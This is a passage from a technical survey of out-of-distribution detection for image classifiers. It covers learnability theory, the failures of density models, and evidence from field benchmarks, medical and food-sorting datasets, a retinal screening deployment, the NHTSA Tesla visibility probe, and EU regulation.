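Fang, Li and colleagues gave the first systematic answers to the more general question of whether any method could learn to detect OOD inputs from familiar examples alone in *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?* (2022). They extended these answers from error rates to AUROC in *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (2024).

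They consider a learner A that sees a sample S of n familiar inputs and no OOD ones. It must then choose a rule from a set H, such as all the rules that a certain neural network can represent. R_D is a rule's error on a mixture D of familiar and OOD inputs. Detection is learnable for a family of mixtures if, for every member of the family,

$$\mathbb{E}_{S}\left[R_D(A(S)) - \inf_{h\in H} R_D(h)\right] \le \epsilon(n)$$

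where ε(n) shrinks to zero as n grows. In plain words, with enough familiar data the learner gets as close as anyone likes to the best available rule, whichever OOD inputs turn up.

Learning to detect out-of-distribution (OOD) inputs is impossible without some restriction on the family of possible distributions. One reason is that the in-distribution and OOD sources can overlap. If both can produce a blank frame, for example, whether a detector should accept it depends on how often each one does, and the training data contain no information about the OOD source.

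Detection may not be learnable even when familiar and unfamiliar inputs never overlap. Suppose the learner has seen familiar inputs at 0.1, 0.2 and 0.4. An input at 0.3 might be familiar, or it might come from an unfamiliar source that falls between the familiar values. If the family of distributions includes both possibilities, no rule is right in both cases, and more data only make the gaps smaller. For the standard neural networks that Fang and colleagues analyse, detection without overlap is learnable only if the number of possible inputs is finite. Digital images meet that condition, but this helps little in practice because a colour image of 32 by 32 pixels with 256 levels per channel can take about 10 to the power of 7,398 forms.

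Fang and colleagues also give conditions under which detection is learnable. If there are finitely many possible training distributions, detection is learnable exactly when each has a single rule that is nearly the best both at accepting familiar inputs and at flagging every OOD source that might accompany them. Detection is also learnable if familiar and OOD inputs together cover a known region fairly evenly and some available rule separates them perfectly. Any part of the region without familiar inputs must then be OOD.

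Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, ask separately whether enough data will eventually suffice and whether one sample size is enough for every member of the family:

| What the learner may assume | Do enough data eventually suffice? | Does one sample size work for all cases? |
|---|---|---|
| No overlap | No | No |
| A gap of a known minimum size | Yes | Yes, if the familiar inputs lie in a region of limited size |
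| No overlap, and one of the two densities changes no faster than a known rate | Yes | Yes, under the same condition |
| No overlap, and the familiar inputs have a density and fill a region without holes or dents | Yes | No |

Detection can succeed when there is a gap between OOD inputs and familiar ones. If OOD inputs are always more than 0.1 away from familiar ones, the detector can accept anything within 0.1 of a training example. It never accepts an OOD input, and it rejects fewer familiar ones as the training examples fill in the familiar region. Fang and colleagues likewise prove that a KNN detector works in the long run when such a gap exists. They identify this case with far-OOD detection and leave open whether near-OOD tasks, which may involve overlap, are learnable.

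Garov and Chaudhuri suggest that detectors may do well on benchmarks because the benchmarks have convenient properties such as a gap. This is plausible when a benchmark tests digits against photographs of animals. The impossibility results are worst-case, so they rule out a detector that works against every possible OOD source but still allow one that works against most sources a system will meet.

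Two kinds of image can look different and still have similar features in a classifier. Pictures of cats and dogs are easy to tell apart, but their features were almost the same in the network trained only on aeroplanes, cats and trucks. A task can therefore be learnable in Fang and colleagues' sense even when no score computed from a particular classifier can solve it.

### Modelling the density of the data

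If the classifier is the problem, one alternative is to model the training images directly and flag any input to which the model gives a low probability density. In *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018) tried this with Glow, a model that converts images into simple random numbers by reversible steps, which lets it compute an exact density. They report the result in bits per dimension, the number of bits needed to encode each pixel value, so fewer bits mean a higher density.

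| Glow trained on | Test images | Bits per dimension |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10 | 3.46 |
| CIFAR-10 | House numbers | 2.39 |
| Pictures of clothing | Pictures of clothing | 2.96 |
| Pictures of clothing | Handwritten digits | 1.83 |

The model trained on animals and vehicles gave pictures of house numbers a much higher density than new pictures of animals and vehicles, a difference of about 3,300 bits per image. Two other types of generative model behaved the same way, and averaging five Glow models made almost no difference. Images of a single colour got the highest density of all.

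Nalisnick and colleagues explain this by the spread of the data. House numbers have roughly the same average pixel values as CIFAR-10 images but vary less around them, so they sit near the middle of the distribution, where the density is highest. For one dimension and equal means, their approximation is

$$\mathbb{E}_{\mathrm{new}}[\log p(x)]-\mathbb{E}_{\mathrm{train}}[\log p(x)] \approx \frac{c}{2}\left(\sigma^2_{\mathrm{train}}-\sigma^2_{\mathrm{new}}\right)$$

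where c measures how sharply the log density curves down from its peak. Whenever the new data vary less, the right-hand side is positive. As this predicts, making images greyer raised their density. The derivation covers only a restricted form of Glow, though the effect itself is wider.

Better models would not remove the difficulty, because density is not the quantity a detector needs. By Bayes' rule, the probability that x is OOD depends on a ratio:

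$$\frac{P(\mathrm{OOD}\mid x)}{P(\mathrm{ID}\mid x)} = \frac{p(x\mid \mathrm{OOD})}{p(x\mid \mathrm{ID})}\cdot\frac{P(\mathrm{OOD})}{P(\mathrm{ID})}$$

Li and colleagues give a simple case. Let familiar inputs follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, written N(0,1), and let OOD inputs follow N(2,1). The ratio of the two densities is

$$\frac{\exp(-(x-2)^2/2)}{\exp(-x^2/2)} = \exp(2x-2)$$

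Suppose both kinds of input are equally common:

| Input | Density under N(0,1) | Density ratio, OOD to familiar | Probability of being OOD |
|---|---|---|---|
| x = −3 | 0.0044 | 0.0003 | 0.03% |
| x = 2 | 0.0540 | 7.39 | 88% |

The input at −3 is almost certainly familiar, but the density of familiar data is 12 times lower there than at 2, so a density detector flags it before the input at 2. Over all inputs, ranking by the true density of the familiar data gives an AUROC of 85.5%, while ranking by the ratio of familiar to unfamiliar density gives 92.1%. A badly wrong model of the familiar data, such as a normal distribution centred at −1,000, would also score 92.1%, because its density falls steadily from left to right across the data, as the ratio does.

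The same conflict appeared in a real network. Li and colleagues gradually made the Gaussians that the Mahalanobis detector fits to a ResNet-50's features spherical. As they did, the Gaussians described familiar images less and less well, but detection of ImageNet-OOD steadily improved.

Density also depends on how the data are recorded. *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection* (Le Lan and Dinh, 2020) shows that even an exact density can rank inputs differently after a reversible conversion of the data. If brightness x is spread evenly between 0 and 1, the values 0.1 and 0.9 have the same density. If a camera stores x² instead, the same two values have densities of 5 and 0.56. The conversion does not change the ratio in Bayes' rule, because it multiplies the numerator and denominator by the same factor.

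Several methods aim to fix the density score. *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality* (2019) proposes flagging inputs whose density is unusually high or unusually low. In a standard normal distribution with 3,072 dimensions, samples almost always lie about 55 units from the centre, so a point at the centre is atypical despite having the highest density. The method worked in many of the hard cases, but results for the same pair of datasets varied drastically between models. Li and colleagues object that what counts as typical depends on what one measures, since the central point is typical when judged by the average of its coordinates.

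*Input complexity and out-of-distribution detection with likelihood-based generative models* (2019) finds that these models assign high densities to simple images regardless of content, and corrects the score for complexity. Havtorn, Frellsen and colleagues argue in *Hierarchical VAEs Know What They Don't Know* (2021) that unfamiliar images often have familiar edges and textures, and they require an input to look familiar at every level of detail. Both papers report strong detection results. Their corrections rely on an assumption about which differences matter, and Li and colleagues argue that some such assumption is unavoidable. Suppose a collection contains equal numbers of dogs and cats, with 1,000 breeds of dog and 10 of cat. A model that captures the breeds exactly will assign a typical dog one-hundredth the probability of a typical cat, although neither is OOD.

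### Pretraining, errors and known outliers

Li and colleagues accept that pretraining on many classes helps. Across 54 networks, the MSP's AUROC on ImageNet-OOD rose roughly in line with ImageNet accuracy until accuracy reached about 75%. Above that, the choice of pretraining data mattered more. The best networks were pretrained on ImageNet-21K, which contains the classes that ImageNet-OOD treats as unknown. Their success shows the value of training on more classes, but it is weak evidence about detecting objects that were also absent from pretraining.

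*One Model, Many Behaviors* (2026) tested 21 out-of-distribution detectors on 56 ResNet-50s trained on the same images in different ways, and found that more accurate networks were not reliably better at detection.

Another reply, from Jaeger and colleagues, is that detectors should catch the classifier's mistakes rather than identify where an input came from. Shao, Song and Ermon (2020) share this goal in *Understanding Classifier Mistakes with Generative Models*, and treat mistakes on OOD inputs as one kind among others, alongside ordinary errors and mistakes on adversarial examples. They model the classifier's features and find that mistakes tend to occur where those features are improbable.

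This answers only half of Li and colleagues' case. It justifies low confidence on familiar but ambiguous images, which the classifier could easily get wrong, but labelling a dog as a truck is a mistake under either aim. If the classifier is as confident about the dog as about real trucks, no confidence threshold will separate the two.

Developers can train a classifier on examples of the unusual inputs they expect, but it may still miss inputs they did not foresee. Li and colleagues trained a network on keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as examples of an extra "other" class. It recognised bottles and cans as "other" but not hamsters or mice, which are more like porcupines than cups. *Dataset Identity, Not Novelty* (2026) likewise notes that theory gives no general guarantee that a rule fitted to one OOD source will work on another.

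Training on outliers can also make a classifier less robust. When Li and colleagues applied outlier exposure to a CIFAR-10 classifier, detection improved on most sets of new classes, but accuracy fell by more than ten points on images of the known classes that were corrupted or came from other collections. They tested one small network with one set of outliers, so the size of the loss may not be typical. The likely cause is more general. A network trained to give low confidence to a wide range of unusual images may also give low confidence to unusual images of the known classes.

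## Evidence from field data and deployed systems

Theory rules out a detector that works on every unfamiliar input, but a classifier in a hospital or factory receives only some of them. Several research groups have built tests from data gathered where classifiers are used, or with the equipment they depend on. These tests also show whether rankings on the standard benchmarks hold elsewhere.

### New hospitals and new camera traps

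*WILDS* (Koh, Sagawa et al., 2020) contains ten datasets in which the distribution shift comes from ordinary use, such as applying a model in a later year or a different country. One dataset has tissue slides from different hospitals, and another has wildlife photographs from different cameras.

Camelyon17 consists of 455,954 small patches from microscope slides of lymph nodes at five hospitals. The classifier labels each patch as tumour or normal tissue. Half the patches contain tumour, so guessing would be right 50% of the time. A standard network was 93.2% accurate on new patches from the hospitals it had trained on and 70.3% accurate on patches from another hospital. Earlier research suggests that the main difference between hospitals is how they stain the tissue. Retraining the same network with different random seeds also changed its accuracy at the new hospital, with a standard deviation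 of 6.4 points.

iWildCam contains 203,029 photographs from 323 camera traps, which are fixed cameras that heat or movement triggers. Koh and colleagues score it with macro F1 instead of accuracy, because ecologists care most about rare species. For one species with precision P and recall R,

$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

The standard network's macro F1 was 47.0% on new pictures from familiar cameras and 31.0% on pictures from new cameras. Macro F1 is the average of the F1 scores for each species, so a species that appears in ten pictures counts as much as one that appears in ten thousand. If 60% of the pictures a classifier labels "ocelot" show an ocelot, and it finds 30% of the ocelots, its F1 for that species is 40%.

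A lower score on new data can mean that the data are unfamiliar or that they are harder. Koh and colleagues illustrate this with a third dataset, in which a model finds wheat heads in overhead photographs. Wheat grows more densely in some regions, and dense wheat is harder to count regardless of the model's training data. They therefore trained a second model that also used some pictures from the new countries. It scored 63.3% there, while the model trained without those pictures scored 49.6%, so most of the pictures from those countries were not simply too hard. The Camelyon17 figures compare slides from different hospitals, so part of that gap could come from difficulty. This is less of a concern for iWildCam, because Koh and colleagues divided hundreds of cameras at random.

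*WILDS* tests the standard benchmarks only indirectly, because it does not rank networks by their ImageNet-C scores. It evaluates three existing training methods that aim to make models cope with changing data. CORAL makes the features from different hospitals or cameras statistically similar. IRM penalises features that would need a different final layer for each hospital or camera, and Group DRO concentrates training on whichever one has the highest loss.

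| Training method | Camelyon17, accuracy at new hospital | iWildCam, macro F1 on new cameras |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 70.3% | 31.0% |
| CORAL | 59.5% | 32.8% |
| IRM | 64.2% | 15.1% |
| Group DRO | 68.4% | 23.9% |

CORAL was the only method that beat standard training on either dataset, and it did so by just 1.8 points. Koh and colleagues also cite an earlier finding that a method that improved robustness on a standard image dataset consistently reduced it on satellite images. Similarly, the label-free accuracy estimates in ODP-Bench worked well on CIFAR-10-C but mostly failed on these two datasets.

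The size of these drops is weak evidence of how often real shifts do harm, because Koh and colleagues chose datasets with large drops. They left out several where a real shift made little difference, including object recognition for driving in new locations and judging online reviews written by new users.

### Photographs of a screen

ImageNet-C corrupts pictures that have already been taken. Poor light changes the picture a camera captures, and later processing cannot restore what the sensor missed. Baek, Park and colleagues (2024), in *Unexplored Faces of Robustness and Out-of-Distribution*, tested classifiers on changes of this kind. They displayed 2,000 ImageNet pictures on a large screen in a darkened room and photographed them with the lamps on and off, varying the camera's light sensitivity, shutter speed and aperture. The resulting dataset, ImageNet-ES, contains 202,000 photographs.

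The next table gives accuracies for some of the 11 networks. "Best manual" is the camera setting that worked best for each network, which nobody would know in advance.

| Network | Original pictures | Automatic exposure | Average of manual settings | Best manual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 86.3% | 32.2% | 50.2% | 80.1% |
| EfficientNet-B0 | 88.1% | 51.4% | 58.1% | 83.8% |
| OpenCLIP, largest version | 94.7% | 79.1% | 77.6% | 94.7% |
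| DINOv2, largest version | 94.7% | 84.3% | 79.6% | 94.2% |

The 11 networks ranked in largely the same order on the photographs as on the originals, with a rank correlation in accuracy of 0.93 for both automatic exposure and the average manual setting. But their accuracy levels changed, and networks within nine points of one another on the originals were 52 points apart under automatic exposure.

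The camera settings mattered as much as the choice of network. At its best camera setting, EfficientNet-B0 was more accurate than an OpenCLIP model about 120 times its size that used automatic exposure. Manufacturers design automatic exposure to produce pictures people like, but some of the photographs that classifiers handled best looked too pale for a person to make out. For a fixed camera in a factory, adjusting the exposure may therefore be cheaper than training a more robust model.

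Baek and colleagues also checked whether training that helps on ImageNet-C helps with a real camera. They fine-tuned a ResNet-50 in several ways:

| Fine-tuning pictures | Original pictures | ImageNet-C | Real camera |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple colour changes | 85.8% | 51.7% | 50.4% |
| Simple colour changes, AugMix and DeepAugment | 85.5% | 57.4% | 49.1% |
| Half replaced by real-camera photographs, no colour changes | 86.0% | 51.8% | 55.8% |
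| All of these | 84.0% | 57.9% | 53.7% |

AugMix and DeepAugment raised the ImageNet-C score by almost six points but lowered the score with the camera by about one. A developer who chose between the first two rows by ImageNet-C score would therefore have picked the slightly worse network for this camera. However, the fine-tuning used only about 1,000 different scenes, and the augmented network did better in a comparison of ready-made networks. A ResNet-50 with AugMix and DeepAugment averaged 61.4% over the manual settings, against 50.2% for an ordinary ResNet-50. That gain may not come from the augmentation, because Baek and colleagues list a larger pretraining set for the augmented network.

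Becker and colleagues suggest that digital corruption may be a poor guide to camera faults because an algorithm that blurs the whole picture evenly does not reproduce real blur, even if the results look alike. Blur from a badly focused lens depends on how far away each object is, and motion blur depends on what moved while the shutter was open.

The ranking of OOD detectors changed more than the ranking of networks. Baek and colleagues ran five detectors on an EfficientNet-B0 and scored them on whether they accepted the photographs that the classifier labelled correctly and rejected the rest. MSP, ODIN and ReAct consistently did better than ViM and ASH. Where the classifier got almost everything wrong, ViM's familiarity score went up. But ViM was the best of the five detectors on five ordinary OOD sets of new classes. Jaeger and colleagues had found the same pattern with artificial corruptions.

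A screen gives off its own light, so it does not cast shadows or reflect a lamp as a real object would. The same group's follow-up, ImageNet-ES-Diverse, uses printed pictures under six kinds of lighting (*Measurement Plasticity*, 2025), though prints are still flat.

### Medical images

Gutbrod, Rauber and colleagues (2025), in *OpenMIBOOD*, extended the OpenOOD benchmark to medicine. They trained three classifiers, drew on 14 datasets and tested 24 post-hoc detectors. As in OpenOOD, the test images range from familiar content in a changed image to entirely unrelated content:

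| Classifier's task | Changed image, same content | Near-OOD | Far-OOD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding dividing cells in tumour tissue | Other slide scanners | Other cancers, some from dogs | Cervical and breast cells prepared in other ways |
| Naming the instrument in gallbladder surgery | Smoke in the view | Instruments from other operations | Bowel polyps, eye surgery |
| Detecting Alzheimer's disease in one kind of brain MRI | Another scanner or kind of MRI | Strokes, brain tumours, CT scans | MRI of the heart or abdomen |

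Gutbrod and colleagues conclude that results from natural-image benchmarks do not carry over to these tasks, and that a developer who picks the top detector from such a benchmark will probably miss a better one. An earlier contest, the Medical Out-of-Distribution Analysis Challenge, found that detectors' performance varied greatly by type of anomaly and that none was robust enough for immediate clinical use.

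The CT scans show why the usual definitions fit medicine badly. They come from the same people as the MRI scans, and the classes are still Alzheimer's disease and no Alzheimer's disease, so by the strict definition the change is only covariate shift. But CT shows brain shrinkage less clearly, and a classifier trained on MRI can hardly be expected to work on it. Gutbrod and colleagues therefore count the CT scans as near-OOD.

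Gutbrod and colleagues disagree with OpenOOD's full-spectrum test, which penalises a detector for flagging a known class in an altered image. Hospitals often have too few images to train a classifier that works on every scanner, so Gutbrod and colleagues want detectors to flag images from a new scanner, and they score this ability separately. A warning about a new scanner is useful to the engineer who installs it, but a radiologist who gets the same warning on every scan will soon ignore it.

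These are separate public datasets, and they can differ in more than their content. For example, Gutbrod and colleagues had to crop black borders out of one set of surgical videos. The detectors may be responding partly to features specific to how one dataset was made, as Yang and colleagues suspected of earlier OOD datasets.

### A machine that sorts food

Factories use sorting machines with cameras to remove stones, glass and spoiled items from food. For *ICONIC-444*, Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger (2026) collected 3.1 million pictures with a prototype of such a machine. Objects slide down a chute, and a camera photographs each one as it falls past a blue light. The dataset has 387 classes of food and 57 of other things, including glass, stones and cigarette butts.

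Contamination is low because the researchers photographed one material at a time and cleaned the machine in between. Independent checkers examined 63,936 of the pictures and found 25 unexpected objects, mostly natural debris such as bits of fruit skin.

Krumpl and colleagues trained classifiers for four tasks, from seven classes of almond to 324 classes of food, and ran 22 detectors on each. The unfamiliar pictures were other foods, non-food objects, photographs from public datasets such as ImageNet, and artificial images that imitate camera faults. GRAM, the most successful detector, checks how features vary together at many layers of the network. Besides FPR@95, Krumpl and colleagues report FPR@99, the share of unfamiliar items accepted when the threshold accepts 99% of the good ones. The table averages over the four tasks and two small networks:

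| Detector | Other foods, FPR@95 | Non-food, FPR@95 | All four groups, FPR@95 | All four groups, FPR@99 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRAM | 35.7% | 19.8% | 14.0% | 23.5% |
| ViM | 45.4% | 32.4% | 26.9% | 44.7% |
| KNN | 43.8% | 33.6% | 29.1% | 49.4% |
| ReAct | 60.5% | 47.7% | 51.7% | 70.5% |
| ASH, better of two versions | 62.5% | 49.6% | 56.2% | 76.7% |
| MSP | 68.8% | 60.7% | 62.3% | 81.5% |

ASH and ReAct led OpenOOD's ImageNet tests, but here they did much worse than KNN and ViM, which measure how unusual the features are. Krumpl and colleagues attribute this to the plain background and steady lighting, which let the features of each class form a tight cluster. The distance between classes was 3.67 times the spread within them, compared with 1.31 on ImageNet, though the comparison is rough because they measured the two with different networks. Their explanation also fits the results on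 the task with 324 classes, which is more like ImageNet and where the ASH family overtook several feature-based detectors.

Training affected the results here too. ViM accepted 84.1% of the other foods with a small ConvNeXt trained from scratch on almonds, but 30.7% with the same design pretrained on ImageNet.

Even GRAM made errors that would be serious for a food company. On the almond task with a ResNet-18, it accepted 90.6% of the wood pellets and 57.6% of the cigarette butts. Its failures on skinned peanuts are easier to understand, since the peanuts look like almonds. On the same task, three detectors based on CLIP accepted 86% to 99% of the unfamiliar pictures on average. CLIP itself could not reliably distinguish the classes of almond, probably because close-up pictures from sorting machines are rare on the web. Newer image–text models may do better.

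Krumpl and colleagues introduced FPR@99 because a factory usually cannot afford to throw away 5% of its good product. The MSP ranked in the middle of the 22 detectors by AUROC, at 81.1%, but third from last by the stricter FPR@99.

### How many alarms are right

Because neither AUROC nor FPR@95 reflects how rare unfamiliar inputs are, a developer has to work out the share of correct alarms separately. Let π be the share of inputs that are OOD, F the share of those that the detector wrongly accepts, and a the share of ID inputs that it accepts. The share of alarms that are right is

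$$\frac{\pi(1-F)}{\pi(1-F)+(1-\pi)(1-a)}$$

Suppose a system receives 100,000 inputs, of which 100 are OOD, and its detector has an FPR@95 of 30%. The detector catches 70 of the 100 OOD inputs. It also flags 5% of the 99,900 ordinary inputs, which makes 4,995 false alarms. Only 70 of the 5,065 alarms, or 1.4%, are correct.

A better detector hardly changes this while the threshold stays where it is. The table repeats the calculation for a flawless detector and, as an illustration, for the average error rates in *ICONIC-444*:

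| Detector | Ordinary inputs accepted | OOD inputs caught, of 100 | False alarms | Alarms that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Example above | 95% | 70 | 4,995 | 1.4% |
| Catches every OOD input | 95% | 100 | 4,995 | 2.0% |
| MSP | 95% | 38 | 4,995 | 0.7% |
| MSP | 99% | 19 | 999 | 1.8% |
| GRAM | 95% | 86 | 4,995 | 1.7% |
| GRAM | 99% | 77 | 999 | 7.1% |

If a detector caught 70 OOD inputs among about 100,000 ordinary ones, it could raise only 70 false alarms for half of its alarms to be correct. It would therefore have to accept 99.93% of the ordinary inputs. Measuring performance at that threshold takes a lot of data, because a test set of 10,000 ordinary images would produce only about seven false alarms.

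Unfamiliar inputs are sometimes more common. If 10,000 of the 100,000 inputs were OOD, the first detector would catch 7,000 of them and raise 4,500 false alarms, so 61% of its alarms would be right. A camera in a fog-prone valley might have that share of OOD inputs in winter and a share near 1% in summer, with the same detector.

Whether 1.4% is acceptable depends on what follows an alarm. If a sorting machine blows a good almond off the line, only that almond is lost. If a specialist needed two minutes to check each flagged medical image, 5,065 alarms would take 169 hours. A driving system that checked its view once a second and flagged 5% of clear views would warn the driver 180 times an hour.

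The calculation understates the MSP's value for catching mistakes, because some of the 4,995 "false" alarms will be ordinary inputs that the classifier got wrong.

### Rejected photographs in Thai clinics

Refusing inputs can cause problems in practice, as happened with Google's screening tool for diabetic retinopathy, damage to the back of the eye that can lead to blindness. For *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System* (2020), Beede, Baylor and colleagues observed the tool in use at 11 clinics in Thailand, where nurses took the photographs.

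To avoid wrong diagnoses, the tool did not grade pictures below a set quality. In the first six months it rejected 393 of 1,838 pictures (21%), often because of poor lighting, since many clinics had no room that the nurses could darken properly. A patient whose picture was rejected could have to travel to a specialist on another day, which frustrated nurses who thought the eye looked healthy.

Most of the rejected pictures presumably showed the right organ and were taken for the right purpose, but in worse conditions than the developers had planned for. FPR@95 is calculated with the detector set to reject 5% of ordinary inputs, but that rate holds only for inputs like those used to set the threshold. If the pictures are darker, the share rejected can rise to almost any level.

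The study did not test the MSP or any other published detector, and the rejection rate alone does not show whether the tool was too strict. Judging this would require a correct diagnosis for each of the 393 pictures and a record of what the tool would have answered. If the tool would have graded most of them correctly, the quality check did more harm than good. Otherwise, the check prevented many errors, and the way to reduce rejections was to take the pictures in a darker room.

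### Tesla's driving software in poor visibility

A system can also fail in the opposite way, by warning too late or not at all. In October 2024 the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) opened an investigation of Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD) software, which steers and brakes while a driver supervises. The investigation followed four crashes in sun glare, fog or airborne dust, one of which killed a pedestrian.

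In mid-2021, Tesla began to drop radar and rely on cameras alone, and it added a "degradation detection" system meant to detect when the cameras' view is poor and warn the driver. NHTSA upgraded its investigation to an engineering analysis, a stage that usually comes before a recall, on 18 March 2026 (*FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions*, 2026). The investigation covers 3,203,754 vehicles, according to Electrek's *Tesla is one step away from having to recall FSD*. The analysis concerns whether the system can detect degraded visibility and alert the driver "with sufficient time to respond" (NHTSA, 2026).

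By then the agency had reports of nine incidents, including one fatal crash and two with injuries, and was looking at six more, according to Just Auto's *NHTSA steps up Tesla FSD probe*. In several of the incidents, FSD had lost track of the vehicle ahead or never detected it. Tesla's own analysis indicated that a later update might have affected three of the nine.

As far as public records show, the case was still open in early December 2026 and there had been no recall. In a letter to Tesla dated 2 July, *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), NHTSA asked for more data and referred to a "potential failure", so it had not yet concluded that there was a defect. According to 快科技's *NHTSA施压特斯拉交出“雷达拯救我们”文件* (2026), a Chinese report based on Electrek's coverage, Tesla had until 12 August to reply, and the agency is also examining a 2024 change by Tesla that turned the visibility warning from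 red to yellow and removed its sound.

Calculating a failure rate from the nine incidents among 3.2 million vehicles would require the number of drives in fog, glare or dust and the share in which the warning came in time. The incidents are also a selected group, because the agency learned of them through crash reports and the news, and Electrek writes that Tesla may have under-reported them. They don't show how a published detector would have performed, since Tesla's system is proprietary and nobody has scored it on the benchmarks.

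The investigation depends on detection delay, which the benchmarks leave out. AUROC and FPR@95 treat every image separately, so a detector gets the same score whether it recognises fog at once or three seconds later. At 108 kilometres an hour, a car covers 90 metres in those three seconds. *OOD-RL-Bench* (Mittag, Dazeley and Vamplew, 2026) includes this delay in a benchmark for systems that act. It injects faults into a simulated lunar lander and measures how long each detector takes to respond. Several detectors identified disturbed sensor readings with high accuracy, but readings that merely arrived late remained difficult to detect. A simulated lander differs greatly from a car in fog, but delay could be measured in the same way on driving video.

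### What regulators ask for

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, requires evidence about a high-risk system's own conditions of use and does not name either benchmark. Article 15 requires these systems to reach "an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness, and cybersecurity" and to be as resilient as possible to errors and faults, including those that arise from their surroundings. It directs the European Commission to encourage the development of benchmarks but sets no test or passing score. Other articles require developers to test each system against measures suited to its intended purpose and to use data that reflect the places and people it is meant for.

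A company could include an ImageNet-C score in its documents, but for a retinal screening tool, test results on photographs from dimly lit clinics would address the Act's requirements far more directly.

In its concept paper *Guidance for Level 1 & 2 Machine Learning Applications*, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (2024) asks applicants to define an operational design domain, the set of conditions in which the system is supposed to work. For a camera that finds runways, these conditions might include altitude, time of day, weather and types of runway lighting. The applicant has to show that the training and test data cover that domain, and the system has to monitor whether its inputs stay within it.

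An OOD detector could do part of that monitoring, but it compares an input with the training data rather than with the domain boundary the engineers drew. A snow-covered runway may be inside the domain and still be rare in the data, like the rare European traffic sign that Hodge and colleagues describe. If the detector flags the runway, the applicant needs more pictures of snowy runways, because a system approved for snow must be able to land in it.
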